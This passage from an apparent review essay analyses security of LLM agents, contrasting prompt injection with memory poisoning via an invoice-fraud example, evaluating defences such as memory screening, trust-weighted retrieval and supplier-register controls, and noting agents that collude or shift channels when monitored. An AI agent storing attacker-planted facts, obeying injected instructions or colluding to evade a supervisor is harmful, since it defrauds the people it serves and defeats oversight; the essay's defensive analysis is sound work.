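Dash and colleagues separate prompt injection from memory poisoning on the grounds that only prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be in the context window every time. The attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected fit this distinction. Of their 57 prompt-injection attacks, 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. Of their 34 attacks on memories and reference collections, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves something stored. The second figure is weak support, because an attack had to depend on stored content to be included in that class.

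The word "present" also needs care. By June, the company may have deleted the fraudster's letter, but the account number is still in the context window because the program copied it there from the notes. The false content is present in both kinds of attack, and only its route into the window differs.

Long sessions make prompt injection harder to distinguish from memory poisoning. An agent may read an injected instruction at its first step and act on it at its fiftieth, while the text stays in its context window. If compaction shortens the history in between, the instruction may remain only in a summary. Whether that summary counts as memory depends on where the designer decided a session ends.

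An attacker's text can start a collusive failure, but the definition doesn't require it. For example, two checkers can misread the same smudged invoice, and pricing agents can learn to keep prices high by following their own companies' instructions.

### Removing memory or the other agents

If the company clears the notes before the June invoice arrives, the reader has no account number to copy and the fraud fails. Clearing the notes would not stop an instruction injected into the June invoice itself. Checking whether clearing the notes stops the attack therefore separates memory poisoning from ordinary prompt injection fairly well.

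The effect of removing the other agents is harder to interpret, because interaction can contribute to a failure in four ways. Yang and colleagues call two of these "composition-induced" and "structurally multi-agent".

| Role of interaction | Meaning | Comparison needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A single agent fails in much the same way | Run the same attack on one agent | One agent with the same notes pays the fraudster just as often |
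| Amplified | A single agent can fail, but interaction makes the failure more likely or more harmful | Run the same attack on one agent and measure the difference | The payer hesitates over a new account until the checker approves it |
| Created by combination | The failure occurs only when agents or steps combine | Test each part separately, then together | Two harmless-looking messages form a harmful request when one agent reads both |
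| Inherently multi-agent | The failure concerns a relation that exists only between agents | Keep the agents connected and change the relation | The reader and the checker conspire |

To apply the first three rows, the company could process the June invoice 100 times with its three agents and 100 times with one agent. If both setups paid the fraudster 80 times, the failure would be inherited. If the three agents paid 80 times and the single agent paid 50 times, interaction would have amplified the failure. If the single agent never paid, the combination would have created it. The single agent would need the same notes, model and payment tool, or the test would also measure the effect of changing those.

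The fraud is probably mostly inherited, since a lone agent would find the same number in the same notes. A company that called it a multi-agent failure might replace the checker's model, which would do little good while the new checker read the same file. An inherited failure can still be disappointing, because the company added a checker to make fraud less likely and the three agents do no better than one.

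For the comparison in the last row, Yang and colleagues point to MESA, a study that removes or masks particular communication links, and CalBench, which compares models and coordination rules while keeping each agent's private information the same. Ahn and Chang used a similar approach when they replaced their malicious agent with an honest one but kept the poisoned record. Much of the effect usually remained, so the record caused a large part of it.

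Such comparisons are uncommon. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, at least one effect could have been inherited or amplified, but only six compared the group with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a group without showing that the group made any difference. In 36 works, at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of these included a comparison focused on the relation between agents. (Some works belong to both sets.)

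### Defences that carry over

Prompt-injection defences that inspect text work poorly against memory poisoning. The defences that Dash and colleagues tested missed most memory attacks that looked like ordinary information. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested an even simpler case with Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company developed.

The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories. Karunanidhi added plain false statements to the stored histories. In one example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the false entry gives the number as 15. The entries contained no instructions or triggers, and Karunanidhi did not try to improve them after the first version. The false entries made up 1.2% of the stored material and reduced the system's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

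Aegis screens everything before storing it. Its filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, with few false alarms on harmless text containing suspicious words. But it blocked none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that better text screening would not solve this, because a filter generally needs outside evidence to tell a false statement from a true one. The result comes from one product, and the attacker knew what questions to expect, but the author had a commercial reason to hope for a better result.

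*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with MINJA, the attack that uses ordinary queries. Dong and colleagues had considered moderation tools and memory-cleaning methods ineffective because the attack's reasoning was plausible and harmless in context. For example, a request to look under a different record can be valid. The 2026 paper adds that few experiments had tested such defences.

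Some defences against prompt injection partly carry over to memory poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues tested markers around outside text, a technique from prompt injection research, together with a rule against saving outside content. The combination protected most of the models they tested, but only against attacks designed to trigger a save.

If screening fails, the program can still favour trusted sources when it retrieves memories. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to each memory's similarity score. With the original settings, this term could overcome a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence had no detectable effect.

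Karunanidhi then increased the weight of the trust term. In a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless, accuracy under attack rose from 31.7% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. In the invoice system, a setting strong enough to hide the fraudster's letter might also hide a real supplier's notice that it had changed banks. Karunanidhi suggests reserving some space for each kind of source instead of penalising one, but has not built such a system.

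Controls on actions work across more threat categories than controls on text. If the payer may use only account numbers from the company's supplier register, it will reject the fraudster's number whether that number came from an injected instruction, a poisoned note or two colluding agents. The same rule would catch an account number that both the reader and the checker had misread. The rule fails if an agent can edit the register, and it doesn't prevent a biased report or a leaked file. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm.

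### The case for treating memory poisoning as delayed injection

There is a good case for classifying memory poisoning as prompt injection rather than as a separate category. Both can enter through the same emails and web pages. Commands to remember something work for the same reason as prompt injection, which is that the model confuses instructions with data. The Gemini demonstration and the promotional links that Microsoft found both used instructions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes MINJA as careful prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out a malicious plan and then save it. In each case, memory seems only to delay the attack's effect.

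The formal definition by Dash and colleagues could support this view too. They write a memory attack as

$$\mathcal{P} = (x_{\mathrm{adv}}, C_i, t)$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, $C_i$ is the write channel and $t$ is the "target instruction" that the attacker wants the agent to store. The attack succeeds if the memory then contains $t$ or a paraphrase of it. On this definition, even a false fact counts as an instruction of a kind, because it tells a later session where to send the money.

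The fraudster's letter best shows that a developer could cure prompt injection completely and still leave an agent open to false facts. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still save the account number and use it later, treating it as data throughout. Dash and colleagues list the confusion of instructions with data as a weakness behind only two of their six attack classes, the two that use commands. For false facts, they instead blame the model's failure to keep track of sources, vague rules about what to save and the lack of any check before writing to memory.

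This reply shows that false facts differ from instructions, but it doesn't show that memory is what makes them different. An invoice with a false account number can deceive an agent the same afternoon without any memory. Two separate distinctions are involved:

| What the attacker's text does | Harm in the same session | Harm in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | Prompt injection | Prompt injection that causes memory poisoning |
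| States a false fact | Ordinary deception | Memory poisoning without prompt injection |

The delayed-injection view fits the top right-hand cell but not the one below it. Memory poisoning deserves its own category because it includes both cells and the company has to search its stored records after either. The lower left-hand cell gets less attention. It could count as environmental manipulation under the taxonomy by Baek and colleagues, but the OWASP list for agents has no obvious entry for it.

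Attackers may still prefer instructions in practice. Plausible false facts rarely affected a later session of OpenClaw, though they did so in about a quarter of attempts on HERMES. *When Agents Remember Too Much* also criticises an earlier attack that fed corrupted data through an agent's tools, because the attack had to store the same content hundreds of times and a memory system that removed duplicates would have stopped it.

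### Whether collusive failure is one category or two

It may not matter to the company whether two agents conspired or made the same mistake, because either way their two approvals were worth no more than one. Yang and colleagues therefore put secret coordination and dependence on a shared source under the same risk. The supplier register would help with both, since it gives the payer evidence that doesn't depend on either agent.

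Baek and colleagues treat collusion and shared blind spots as different because colluding agents can exploit the way a group makes decisions, for example by telling different agents different things or hiding their actions from a supervisor. Colluding agents may also move to another channel when the company adds a monitor, whereas a shared blind spot stays the same.

The difference also affects how much the company could lose. If it pays 1,000 invoices a year, averaging €2,000, and a shared blind spot affects 1% of them regardless of size, the expected cost is about €20,000 a year, and last year's errors are a reasonable guide to next year's. Two colluding agents could approve every small invoice correctly and wait for one worth €500,000, which would make their good record misleading.

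It therefore makes sense to use one name for the consequence, loss of independence, and separate names for its two causes. The fraud in May and June shows why. An attacker planted the error, but the reader and the checker shared it without conspiring, because they used the same notes.

### Gaps in the evidence

Baek and colleagues examined in detail 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups. Seven of the 22 also tested a defence, but only two of those involved groups. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed test single agents. This adds little independent evidence, because ten of the benchmarks come from the same 22 studies.

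The selected studies cover harm that crosses from one session to another less thoroughly. One exception is AgentLAB, which plants a false memory and tests its effect in a later scenario. The studies also give less coverage to failures of human approval. The taxonomy's entry for prompt injection cites ten works, while its entry for manipulated approvals cites two, neither of which is among the 22 studies.

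This second gap matters because companies often rely on a person to approve risky actions. Baek and colleagues warn that people may trust an agent's explanation too readily, or face so many requests that they stop reading them. In June, an employee who saw only the extract, the matching note and the checker's approval would probably have approved the payment too, and this third approval would have been based on the same letter as the other two.

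Baek and colleagues caution that these counts describe their own selection and don't establish gaps in the whole field. The caution is necessary because Yang and colleagues found 44 evaluations that all concern groups of agents. Even in this larger set, 42 evaluations kept the same agents from start to finish, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new ones. The results may therefore provide little evidence about open systems in which unfamiliar agents join and leave.

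Failures without an attacker are missing because most security taxonomies deliberately exclude them. Suppose the letter in May had come from the real supplier, with one digit mistyped. Steps 2 to 4 would be the same and the money would still go to the wrong account. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors and hallucinations, and Dash and colleagues' definition requires text from an attacker. Baek and colleagues include misaligned behaviour only if someone induced it, implanted it or could exploit it. OWASP's "cascading failures" might cover the mistyped digit. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of ordinary failures in groups of agents is probably a better place to look, so a company would need a list like that as well as its security list.

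Research on repairing the damage is scarce. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 452 safeguards by purpose:

| Purpose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Limit the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Repair what the attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery, for example through revocation or incident response | 2 | 0.4% |

The two coders agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by their disagreement. In the same collection, only 32 of the 278 direct assessments of a safeguard against an attack found strong protection.

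Yang and colleagues say that after stopping an attack from spreading, defenders must also find everything derived from the original compromise, withdraw any authority it gained, repair the stored information and check that the system is secure again. For the invoice company, that would include cleaning the notes and cancelling any scheduled payments to the false account.

Finally, attack success rates from different studies often can't be compared. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations calculated such a rate, but they counted different events. The same problem can arise within one experiment. Say the company tests the fraudster's letter 100 times, with these invented results:

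| Event | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Reader saves the false number | 40 |
| Checker then approves it | 30 |
| Payer then sends the money | 24 |

The company could correctly report any of four attack success rates, depending on what it counts. The rate is 40% if success means writing to memory and 24% if it means a payment. It is 60% if the company counts payments only among the tests where the false number reached the notes, and about 31% (94 out of 300) if it counts affected agents. Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether a rate is per agent, per message or per run, and exactly which event counts as success.

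None of these rates would measure how useful the notes still are. Karunanidhi points out that a false entry can push a true one out of the search results even if the agent never repeats the false claim. If the payer found both account numbers suspicious and paid nobody, the attack success rate would be zero, but the supplier would still be unpaid.
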